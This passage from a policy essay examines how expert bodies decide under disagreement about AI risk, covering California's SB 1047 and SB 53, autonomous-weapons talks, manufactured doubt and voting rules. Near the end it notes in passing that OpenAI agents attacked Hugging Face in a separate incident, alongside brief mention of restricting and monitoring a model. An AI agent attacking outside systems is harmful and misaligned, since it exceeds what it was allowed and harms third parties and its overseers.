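The same rules require the report to explain where and why the wider expert community disagrees. This is separate from recording the advisers' own objections, because an adviser can accept that experts are divided and still think the report describes the division unfairly.

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, McDermid and colleagues, 2024) reports disagreement openly. One of its main conclusions, reproduced in Digital Scholarship's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, is that experts disagree about the pace of future progress, which they variously think could be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. It also covered differing opinions on extreme risks such as large-scale unemployment and AI-assisted terrorism, according to Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement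 among experts on AI safety*. The report is more candid than the UN panel's account of where AI is heading. But a government can't tell from the phrase "slow, rapid or extremely rapid" how many experts hold each view or what evidence would distinguish between the views.

Accounts of who controlled the text differ slightly. The interim edition, published by Britain's technology department as *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (DSIT, 2024), has a disclaimer that gives the Chair "ultimate responsibility" but adds that the report doesn't represent his views or those of any other individual. Its abstract gives the independent experts, led by the Chair, "full discretion" over the content. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), published in February with contributions from more than 100 experts, also gives the experts "full discretion".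 The 2024 rules were due for review before that edition, so its advisers may not have had the same right to a footnote.

Governments will often read the safety report alongside the UN panel's, and the two are less independent than they look. Bengio has a leading role in both. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist on the UN panel, was India's representative on the advisory panel for the January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The UN panel also cites the 2026 edition for some of its central claims, including that assurance of safety largely depends on the goodwill of developers. When the two reports agree, a government should treat that as somewhat stronger evidence than a single report, but much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent reports.

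### How the public reacts

Officials may worry that people will stop trusting experts who disagree in public. Most experiments on this question are about climate change and other scientific topics, and they give the worry some support.

In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues told some of their 10,527 participants how strongly climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. The message reduced misperceptions of that agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, so the typical person who read it judged the agreement more accurately than about 68% of those who had not. It changed participants' own beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations and had no direct effect on their support for public action.

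Dissent may have a larger effect on policy support. *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) reports a survey experiment with about 1,000 Americans in which even modest scientific dissent reduced support. The two experiments used different questions and populations, so they don't establish that dissent generally matters more than agreement. They do suggest why companies that profit from delay have sometimes exaggerated scientific doubt.

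People react better to uncertainty when the experts agree with each other. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that disagreement among scientists tended to have negative effects, while error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Admitting uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when the researchers expressed it in words rather than numbers.

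Howe, MacInnis and colleagues found in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019) that Americans trusted scientists more when a forecast of sea-level rise included a best and a worst case. This gain in trust disappeared when the scientists added that unpredictable storm surges made it impossible to quantify the full effects of sea-level rise.

These results give a panel a reason to present a dispute as a range, as the second panel did with "30 in 1,000, give or take 25". The public might trust the panel more, but that trust isn't worth having if it depends on readers not knowing that the experts disagree. Climate scientists could advertise their consensus because they had one, but experts have no consensus on many questions about AI. None of these experiments tested signed dissents with reasons, or advice on AI, so nobody knows how much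 trust a panel would lose by being candid about disagreement. The release panel could publish both estimates beside the range and explain that one comes from short tests and the other from a clinic.

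## When does disagreement stall a decision?

A decision has stalled when nobody makes it and nobody has a good reason to wait. The cause may be a voting rule or someone who benefits from delay, though people often blame the experts for failing to agree. The table lists five ways a decision can stall.

| Route | What an observer would see | What would remove the block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One party can block | Most members agree, and the text shrinks to what the last objector will sign | A different voting rule, or an agreement among the willing |
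| Proof cannot arrive in time | Calls for more research, without a result or date that would be enough | A deadline, and a default if the evidence doesn't come |
| The problem is unsettled | Each side's evidence answers a question the other side isn't asking | Separate decisions on separate problems |
| Nobody can close the discussion | Each body refers the matter to another | A named person or body who must decide by a set date |
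| Someone spreads doubt on purpose | A company disputes in public what its own research shows | Access to the company's findings, and independent tests |

A single dispute can stall a decision in several of these ways at once. Personal hostility makes all of them worse, but ending the hostility would not change a voting rule or supply missing evidence.

### One country can block a treaty

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Countries have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

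At the members' review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Diplomats said Russian objections over procedure forced the cancellation of several formal meetings (The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026). After talks that ran past four in the morning, the members settled on two more years of work. A group of governmental experts will develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

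Expert disagreement doesn't seem to have caused the deadlock. Before the conference, the same group had reached consensus on elements of possible rules but left their legal status open, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Better data on how reliably a weapon identifies its targets would probably not settle the legal question, because a country that makes such weapons can accept every technical finding and still not want a treaty. However, government experts represent their states, so their consensus is weaker evidence than agreement among independent scientists. They may also have chosen wording vague enough for everyone to accept.

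The compromise leaves the block in place, because the members will need consensus again when the group reports. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for talks outside the convention. Campaigners against landmines took that route and got a treaty in 1997, but the United States, Russia and Israel never joined it.

### California's first attempt

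In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, which applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to test whether such a model could enable a mass-casualty attack or help someone create a biological weapon, and to be able to switch off any model they controlled. The state Senate approved it 32 to 1 in May, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

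Prominent AI researchers then took opposite sides in public. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill. With the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, they argued that catastrophic risks were probable enough to justify safety tests and might emerge within years. Their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. The bill required no licence and let companies assess their own risks.

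The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it. According to the business lobby CalChamber (2024), she warned that restricting openly released models would be a "death knell" for academic AI, because students learn by studying such models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, considered fears of an existential threat premature (VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown*). Nearly all of these people were technical experts, so the dispute was not between technical and social experts.

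Fortune (2024) reports that critics also objected to the bill's focus on the models themselves. This was a dispute about which problem to solve. A model that could help build a weapon is dangerous wherever a company deploys it, so someone who fears that danger has reason to regulate the model. Someone who worries about unfair hiring decisions has reason to regulate the use of models in hiring, even if the model is small and cheap.

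Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that the bill would impose strict standards on even the basic functions of large models and might miss smaller, equally dangerous ones. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he wanted a law informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and capabilities, and he did not say what the analysis would have to show.

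A demand for evidence can block a law for years if only experience of real disasters counts as evidence. Suppose each new frontier model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that 299 models in a row cause none is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%. So companies would have to release about 300 models without a catastrophe before anyone could rule out a 1% risk with 95% confidence. At 20 releases a year, that would take 15 years, and the early models would reveal little about the later ones. Legislators who want to regulate only "demonstrable" risks may come close to asking for this kind of proof, though Newsom did not.

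Some members of Congress wanted federal regulation instead. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* called that a "pipe dream", given Republican opposition. If California waits for Congress and Congress doesn't act, nobody makes a decision. Newsom used his authority to decide on this bill, but the wider question of how California should regulate frontier AI remained open for another year.

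### What the working group changed

Newsom asked Li and two other academic leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a working group. Li had opposed SB 1047, but the reviewers of the group's draft included Bengio and Lessig, as well as Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who had predicted that the bill would help foreign open-source models overtake American ones. The group published its final report in June 2025, after receiving more than 60 feedback submissions.

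In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) write that some experts still thought the less certain risks, such as AI-enabled biological attacks, were decades away, while others thought AI could harm society on a large scale within months. The report does not settle this dispute, but it rejects the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence. Governments can also use simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries. The report points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage.

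They also recommended rules that would produce evidence, such as requirements to publish safety practices and report incidents. These rules can be useful whether the worried or the sceptical experts are right.

Events in the months after the veto gave both sides some support. Several companies reported that their models were getting closer to helping novices make dangerous weapons, which made the supporters' concern look more reasonable. DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, built a highly influential model, which supported Newsom's doubts about regulating by size.

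Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. He amended it to include the working group's findings after the final report came out, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The table compares SB 53 with SB 1047. SB 1047's liability rules are taken from Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), and SB 53's provisions are from the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

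| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, enacted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Those that cost over $100 million to train | Those that took over 10²⁶ computing operations to train |
| Testing | Developers must test for specified dangers | Large developers must publish and follow their own framework for assessing catastrophic risk |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to switch off models they control | No such duty |
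| Oversight | A new state board | Reports to the existing Office of Emergency Services |
| Penalties | Liability for catastrophic harm | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |

A "large" developer has annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is at most 0.2% of its revenue.

The new law clearly shows the working group's influence. Starting in 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of who is covered. It must consider how soon developers can tell whether the law applies to them, how complicated this is to determine, and whether outsiders can check. Bommasani and colleagues had proposed nearly the same three considerations and warned that disputes over measurement could stall a law after it passes.

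The legislature did not follow all of the group's advice. Bommasani and colleagues had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information as key ways to increase transparency. The law's opening findings repeat that sentence almost word for word but omit "third-party evaluations". According to LegiPlex, an earlier version of SB 53 required annual independent audits. The final law does not, and large developers need only describe how they use outside assessors and disclose how involved those assessors were. Dropping the audits made the law easier for both sides to accept, but it removed the strongest means of checking what companies report.

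### Did the experts' disagreement cause the veto?

Newsom's own account suggests that the disagreement had some influence on him. He had watched two AI leaders argue for and against SB 1047 backstage at a conference. He later said that with such bills "it depends on who the last person on the call was", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024).

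But many of those callers had money at stake. Michigan Public (2024) reports that OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, as did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and industry associations that represent Google and Meta. In the first half of 2024, Google and Facebook spent nearly $800,000 lobbying on the bill and dozens of other policies. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his recall.

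None of this proves that the lobbying worked. Elon Musk supported SB 1047, and Newsom signed a law that year against "addictive feeds" for children despite opposition from a trade group whose members include Meta and Google.

The experts' views also overlapped with commercial interests. LeCun worked for a company that opposed the bill, which doesn't make his arguments wrong but makes it harder to tell his expert judgement from his employer's influence. Commercial interest is less likely to explain why more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill. They included Jan Leike, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, which opposed it (Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024)).

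SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, is more informative than his remarks. Like SB 1047, it covers only very large models and ignores what people use them for, the two features he had criticised. If these had been his main reasons for the veto, he should have objected again. The blogger thezvi argued at the time, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, that Newsom would have been even less likely to sign a bill that covered more models.

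Experts were still divided in 2025, but the new law demanded much less of companies than the vetoed bill had. Concern for the industry therefore probably mattered more to the veto than the scientific dispute did, though the dispute made the veto easier to defend. The working group's report may also have reassured Newsom. He received the report and the lighter bill within months of each other, so nobody can say how much each contributed to his decision to sign.

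### Doubt spread on purpose

Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm. In public, the companies emphasised uncertainty and supported organisations that called for more studies. "Doubt is our product," one executive wrote. The first American rules on warning labels came in 1966 and required only a statement that smoking "may be hazardous". Bommasani and colleagues compare this with the oil industry, where ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming fairly accurately while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

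The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway connect the two campaigns in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). A few prominent physicists, including Frederick Seitz and Fred Singer, worked with the tobacco industry or its allies and later disputed climate science. Oreskes and Conway think these men acted mainly because they believed in free markets and feared regulation. If they are right, an observer who looked only at funding would have misunderstood much of the campaign.

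Observers rarely have a company's internal documents while the dispute is going on, so philosophers have looked for other signs of harmful dissent. Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner, in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (2015), propose four conditions that together are enough to identify it:

- Wrongly rejecting the disputed claim would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research breaks established standards.
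- It protects producers from false alarms at the expense of protecting the public from harm.
- The producers and the public who bear these risks are largely different people.

Suppose the chatbot company published a one-week study finding no dependence among its users. If researchers normally follow users for months, the study would break an accepted standard. It would spare the company a false alarm but leave users to bear any harm it missed. If that harm was severe, the study would meet all four conditions, even if its authors sincerely believed the result.

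Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann object in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that no such criteria reliably identify harmful dissent, and that people could use them to silence honest critics. Their objection is a serious one for AI, where critics often dispute the standards themselves. Bommasani and colleagues describe current methods of evaluating AI as "nascent and ad hoc". When a field has not agreed on how to measure a risk, it is hard to say that a sceptic has broken its rules.

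People can also use suspicion about motives to avoid an argument. Several supporters of SB 1047 had ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement with a strong interest in the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival. Garry Tan, head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, dismissed a list of them as "EA just doing EA things", a remark that gave legislators no reason to think the bill was bad.

Y Combinator also circulated a letter claiming that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. In fact, the bill made it perjury to lie about a model's design or testing. Legislators could correct the letter's claim by reading the bill, whatever they thought of the signers.

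Comparing what a company says publicly with what it knows privately is usually safer. SB 53 makes this easier by prohibiting frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so honest sceptics have little to fear. It also protects employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report a danger.

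Bommasani and colleagues do not claim that AI companies behave like tobacco companies, and some commenters on their draft pointed out that AI companies publish safety reports voluntarily. But the public can't know what those reports leave out unless an employee or an outside tester can disclose it.

### When waiting is the right decision

Suppose the chatbot company values full release at +10 if dependence is rare and −30 if it is common, and values never releasing the product at 0. It thinks there is an 80% chance that dependence is rare. A three-month trial would show which is true, but the delay would subtract 2 points.

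Release now: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = +2

Wait for the trial: 0.8 × 10 − 2 = +6

The company should wait, because it can still release the chatbot if the result is good and avoids the loss if the result is bad. Waiting is better than immediate release whenever the loss from delay is less than the chance of the bad outcome multiplied by the loss it would cause, which here is 0.2 × 30 = 6. If the company were 95% sure that dependence was rare, this threshold would fall to 1.5 and the company should release the chatbot at once.

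The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a similar argument about nature in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A government that leaves a valley alone can still build there later, but it can't easily restore a valley it has destroyed. This gives the government an extra reason to wait if better information is coming.

The argument for waiting depends on the trial producing useful evidence. If dependence takes longer than three months to appear, as the psychologist suspects, the company might end the trial just as uncertain and 2 points worse off. The argument also depends on a release being hard to reverse. If the company could withdraw the chatbot quickly and limit the loss to 5 points, waiting would be worth at most 0.2 × 5 = 1 point, less than the 2 points lost to the delay.

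The effects of waiting can be hard to reverse too. Researchers were already warning about weak computer security in the 1970s, when the internet's predecessor connected a small, trusted community. In 1988 a student's program spread out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of machines on the internet within a day. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the internet's early security flaws were effectively locked in by the time it became commercial.

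California's delay was partly justified. Newsom commissioned a specific piece of work, received it within nine months and signed a law three months later. No AI catastrophe came to light in the meantime, but that is weak evidence that waiting was safe, because a year with a 1% risk of catastrophe would usually pass without one. The delay also left the state without the testing and shutdown duties in SB 1047.

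Two more years of talks on autonomous weapons are harder to defend. The main open question is whether the states that oppose binding rules will accept them, and no study due by 2028 is likely to answer it. Meanwhile, armed forces are building more autonomy into their weapons.

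## How can a body decide while its experts still disagree?

A body whose experts disagree should first check whether they would choose different options. If they would all choose the same one, the body can act at once. Otherwise, it needs a way of choosing that doesn't depend on one expert persuading another.

### Does the disagreement change the choice?

Suppose the release panel can't agree on how likely the companion chatbot is to cause widespread harm. The company scores the loss from each option under each possibility, with 100 as the worst.

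| Option | Loss if the harm is widespread | Loss if it is not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full release | 100 | 0 |
| Restricted release | 30 | 5 |
| Holding back | 10 | 15 |

Holding back has a cost either way, because some lonely people would turn to a rival's product and others would go without. If p is the probability that the harm is widespread, the expected losses are:

Full release: 100p

Restricted release: 30p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 25p

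Holding back: 10p + 15(1 − p) = 15 − 5p

Full release is best when 100p is less than 5 + 25p, which means p is below about 6.7%. Restricted release is best from there up to 33.3%, and holding back is best above that.

If the evaluator says 10% and the psychologist says 30%, both figures are above the 6.7% threshold and support restricted release, so the company gains nothing by making them argue about the number. If they say 2% and 20%, their figures are slightly closer together, but the disagreement now affects the decision because the evaluator's figure is below the threshold and supports full release, while the psychologist's is above it and supports restriction.

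The losses depend partly on value judgements. Someone who cares more about adults' freedom might put the loss from a harmful full release at 40 instead of 100. Full release would then be best at any probability below 33.3%, so both 2% and 20% would favour it. The experts' dispute would no longer affect the decision, even though neither expert had learned anything new about the chatbot. The company should set the losses before it hears the estimates, or at least test several sets of losses. Otherwise it can adjust the losses until they support the launch it wanted.

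### Choosing by regret

With estimates of 2% and 20%, the company could take the average, 11%, and choose restricted release. But an average gives both experts equal weight, and the company may have no good reason to do that. It could instead use minimax regret, which doesn't require weights. An option's regret is how much worse it would be than the best option if a particular expert were right. The company would find each option's largest regret, then choose the option for which that figure is smallest.

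| Option | Expected loss at 2% | Regret at 2% | Expected loss at 20% | Regret at 20% | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full release | 2 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Restricted release | 5.5 | 3.5 | 10 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Holding back | 14.9 | 12.9 | 14 | 4 | 12.9 |

Restricted release is again the better choice. If the evaluator is right, restricting release is too cautious and results in a loss of 3.5, but full release would result in a loss of 10 if the psychologist is right.

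One good objection to this rule is that a single extreme adviser can change the result. If a fifth adviser joined and said 90%, the largest regret for restricted release would rise to 17, and the company would hold the chatbot back. Anyone who wants that outcome therefore has a reason to exaggerate. Another objection is that the rule doesn't account for how credible each expert is. If the company had good grounds for giving the evaluator nine times as much weight as the psychologist, the weighted probability would be 3.8%, which favours full release, but minimax regret would still lead to restriction.

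The rule's recommendation can change when the company loses an option it wasn't going to choose. Suppose the two experts say 2% and 70%. With all three options available, restricted release has the smallest maximum regret, 11 against 12.9 for holding back. If a regulator then bans full release, the maximum regret for holding back falls to 9.4, because the best remaining option at 2% is not as good as full release was. The company would switch from restricting the chatbot to holding it back, which is hard to justify.

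Minimax regret is more useful as a check than as a rule. When it leads to the same decision as the average, as it does for 2% and 20%, the company has less reason to worry about how it weighted the experts. When the decisions differ, the choice depends on how much the company trusts each expert, and the company should explain its reasons.

### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

Experts may also find a measure they can all support without settling their dispute. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. People agree on a particular result and a modest explanation for it, and leave their deeper principles out. For example, two people can support the same law protecting endangered species, one because she thinks we owe it to nature and the other because an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

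One of Sunstein's cases is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others wanted punishments that would deter crime, but nobody had evidence on how small differences in sentences affect crime. The commission gave up on both approaches and based its guidelines mainly on the average of past sentences. Sunstein warns that those sentences may have reflected ignorance or prejudice, so the members' agreement doesn't show that the guidelines were good.

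He also thinks such agreements make defeat easier to bear. People on the losing side "lose a decision, but not the world", because nobody has officially rejected their principles and they may win next time.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, apply the idea to AI policy and recommend it when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent. For example, some researchers fear that criminals will misuse today's models and others fear much more advanced systems, but both groups could support the same precautions before anyone publishes risky work. Bristow and colleagues likewise find that the ethics and safety camps support many of the same policy proposals.

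All four advisers on the release panel might accept restricted release, each for their own reasons, without any of them having to say whether lonely adults should be free to take the risk. For example, the lawyer might want a test of the advertising claim, while the psychologist might value the cap because it limits how many people are harmed.

The method fails if there is no such measure. A psychologist who thinks it wrong to sell artificial companionship to lonely people can't support a trial for any reason. It also fails if the parties agree only on a phrase. Stix and Maas contrast a certification scheme, whose specified safety tests people can carry out, with the principle that developers should ensure responsible AI development. They warn that when people agree on such a vague principle, they stop debating their principles and still have no policy.

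Even a precise agreement may not last. Because the parties never discussed their reasons, they may not know which new facts, such as the result of a trial, would break it. Stix and Maas also acknowledge that a hasty agreement can cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. They assume AI policy is too urgent to wait for that conversation, but accept that others may disagree.

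### Unanimity, majority or one person

If no measure satisfies everyone, the body needs a rule for ending the discussion. The release panel would make no recommendation under a unanimity rule, because its members are split among all three options. Under a plurality rule, where the option with the most votes wins, it would recommend restriction, which has two votes while the other options have one each.

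Restriction would probably also beat each alternative three to one in a head-to-head vote. The psychologist would prefer it to full release, and the evaluator would prefer it to holding back. An option that beats every other head-to-head is called a Condorcet winner.

Hastie and Kameda (2005), in *The Robust Beauty of Majority Rules in Group Decisions*, compared nine decision rules in a simulation. Majority and plurality did about as well as much more laborious rules, such as averaging every member's judgement of every option. Plurality also matched the rule that selects a Condorcet winner. An experiment with people confirmed the main results, but the researchers formed "nominal" groups by combining the answers of people who did not deliberate together. *Long live the majority* (2006), a blog post about the study, points out that members of real groups often differ more in expertise. A group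 might then do better to follow its best member, if it could identify that person without too much trouble.

Requiring more than a simple majority may make a group less accurate. *Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule* reports an experiment in which members of groups of five or seven each looked at a noisy display and voted on whether it contained a signal. The groups were most accurate under a simple majority and became less accurate as the required majority grew.

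Suppose, for example, that five advisers each have a 70% chance of correctly judging whether a product is safe, and that they make their mistakes independently. The table compares requiring a majority to vote for release with requiring all five to do so.

| Rule for release | Chance of releasing a safe product | Chance of releasing a dangerous product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three of five votes | 84% | 16% |
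| Five of five votes | 17% | 0.2% |

Requiring unanimous approval prevents nearly all dangerous releases but also blocks most safe ones. If half of all products are safe, the rule is worth using only when releasing a dangerous product does more than about four times as much harm as blocking a safe one. That seems unlikely for a chatbot with an exaggerated advertisement, but the ratio may be far higher for a model that could help build a weapon.

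A voting rule also affects what people say before they vote, and the best evidence on this comes from juries. Reid Hastie and two colleagues showed 69 twelve-member mock juries the same filmed murder trial. They told some juries that they needed all twelve votes for a verdict, others ten, and others eight. *Understanding the Jury with the Help of Social Science* (Saltzburg, 1985) reviews the results.

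| Votes needed | Juries | Average discussion | No verdict | First-degree murder | Second-degree murder | Manslaughter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 23 | 138 minutes | 3 | 0 | 13 | 7 |
| 10 | 23 | 103 minutes | 0 | 5 | 13 | 5 |
| 8 | 23 | 75 minutes | 1 | 1 | 13 | 8 |

Juries that didn't have to be unanimous tended to vote sooner, and members of small factions were less likely to speak. Hastie's team thought first-degree murder, the most serious verdict, was clearly too harsh. No unanimous jury returned that verdict, which the team counted in favour of unanimity. But Saltzburg thinks a reasonable jury could have reached any verdict on this evidence, including an acquittal, and that unanimous juries may have compromised. He also suspects that jurors who needed only ten or eight votes thought the researchers wanted them to stop as soon as they had enough.

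Real juries show some of the same behaviour. *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement* (Diamond, Rose and Murphy, 2005) analysed video recordings of 50 civil juries in Arizona, where six of eight jurors could decide a case. Most juries debated the evidence seriously, and 33 were unanimous anyway. But one foreperson began by telling the others they didn't have to "sit here and argue with one person". In the 16 juries that outvoted someone, jurors on both sides rated the discussion as less thorough and their colleagues as less open-minded than jurors on unanimous juries did. Diamond and colleagues found no sign that the outvoted jurors were irrational or eccentric.

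Difficult cases may partly explain those ratings, since they divide juries and leave people dissatisfied. Still, the two studies suggest that a majority can stop listening once it has enough votes. The chair of an expert panel could reduce this risk by asking each dissenter for her strongest fact before any vote and requiring the majority to answer it. Saltzburg suggested a similar instruction for jurors, but Hastie's team hadn't tested one.

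Unanimity works differently on an AI panel than in court. In 49 American states, a jury in a serious criminal case must be unanimous both to convict and to acquit (Povilonis, 2026). If the jurors can't agree, the jury is hung and prosecutors can usually try the case again. A chatbot, however, is either on the market or off it while advisers disagree. If releasing it requires unanimity, one adviser can block the release, and the same is true of withdrawing it.

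The third possibility is for a named decision-maker, such as a chief executive or a minister, to hear the experts and then decide. This is fast and makes clear who is responsible. It also suits disputes about values, which four specialists have no special authority to settle by vote. But one person can make a mistake that a majority would have caught, or can listen mostly to whoever lobbied last. A sensible combination, though no study here has tested it, would be for the experts to discuss, vote and report the count, and for the decision-maker to publish reasons if she overrules the majority.

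### Deadlines, review dates and triggers

A deadline is useful only if everyone knows what will happen when it passes. If the chatbot will be fully released unless the panel agrees otherwise within five weeks, the evaluator can get her way by prolonging the argument. The psychologist can do the same if the default is to hold the chatbot back. Restricted release is a better default because it is neither expert's first choice, so neither gains much by stalling.

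A review date also needs a default outcome if the company doesn't act. If the company only promises to review the restricted release after three months, the product may by then have customers whom nobody wants to upset. If permission for the release instead expires on that date unless the company renews it, the people who want to continue have to justify it.

A trigger goes further by committing the company to a particular action if a test gives a certain result. The panel has to agree on the test, who will run it, the threshold, and what the company must do and by when. For example, an outside clinic could give the dependence questionnaire to all users after three months. If more than 20 in 1,000 scored above the cut-off, the company would have a week to stop accepting new users.

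The evaluator and the psychologist can both sign this, because each expects the result to prove her right. They are also more likely to agree on a fair threshold before they know the result. Deciding in advance what to do if the facts turn out badly overcomes the main weakness of an incompletely theorised agreement.

A smaller trial is more likely to miss a problem by chance. Suppose the true rate is 25 in 1,000, which should set off the trigger. In a trial with 1,000 users, there is about an 18% chance that no more than 20 will score above the cut-off. With 10,000 users, the chance is below 1%. But a larger trial exposes more people to harm, so the psychologist may prefer a smaller one with a lower threshold, even though that would sometimes stop a harmless product.

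Triggers can also measure the wrong thing. If dependence develops too slowly for a three-month test to detect, the agreement may make it harder for the psychologist to object afterwards. The panel should therefore let any member call an early review if she has new evidence of a danger the test would miss.

### Acting on a danger nobody has proved

When the evidence is inconclusive, the burden of proof determines which option a body takes. A company can release a product until someone shows that it is dangerous, or restrict it until someone shows that it is safe enough. The body can use the losses to help decide where the burden should lie. In the first table, full release is best only if the probability of widespread harm is below 6.7%. The company should therefore restrict the chatbot unless the evidence puts the risk below that figure, and the psychologist doesn't have to prove that harm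 is likely.

OpenAI used a similar burden of proof in August 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards it needs as its models become more dangerous. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level.

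Before the question was settled, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored it for risky actions during training and testing. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as "preliminary".

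On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was at the Critical level, because in further tests the model had found new flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack (OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)). The company had tightened its controls 25 days earlier, while the question was still open. If it had waited for proof, its staff would have spent those weeks working on a Critical model under weaker controls. If Astra had turned out to be less capable, the precautions would have caused some delay.

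The case has limits as a model for other bodies. In its statements, OpenAI described uncertain evidence but didn't say whether its experts disagreed. The company also wrote the framework, interpreted the tests and judged its own safeguards sufficient for release. An outside regulator might have demanded more. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, but this followed a separate incident in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, so the doubts about Astra don't explain all of its caution that summer.

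Taken literally, "cannot rule out" is also too strict a test, because nobody can rule out every danger. A body that insisted on doing so would never release anything, just as a legislature that insists on seeing catastrophes first may never regulate. OpenAI avoided this problem by applying the test to a defined capability and allowing a release once it judged the safeguards good enough. When other bodies impose a restriction, they should likewise specify what evidence would be enough to lift it.

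### Can experts settle the facts and citizens the values?

One appealing option is to divide the work. Experts would estimate how likely the harm is, and an elected body or a citizens' assembly (a group of randomly chosen members of the public) would decide how much each outcome matters. For the chatbot, the experts would supply the probability and the assembly would fill in the table of losses, because experience in testing software doesn't qualify the evaluator to decide how much a lonely adult's freedom matters.

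Sunstein's account of judges supports part of this division. He thinks courts should usually avoid grand moral theories, partly because they lack a democratic mandate, but that politicians may openly appeal to them. Expert panels also lack a mandate, so they have good reason to stick to narrow agreements and leave the larger question of values to someone the public can vote out.

But experts can't establish the facts without making some value judgements. Suppose the psychologist has to choose the cut-off for dependence on her questionnaire. With a low cut-off, she will count some people who are merely fond of the chatbot, and with a high one, she will miss some who are in trouble. If she thinks missing people in trouble is worse, she will choose the low cut-off and report more dependence. The assembly would receive her figure as a fact, although it depends on her view of which mistake is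 worse.

The philosopher Richard Rudner made this argument about science in general in 1953. He said scientists must decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accept a hypothesis, and that the decision should depend on how serious a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report a hypothesis's probability, without accepting or rejecting it, and let others decide what to do.

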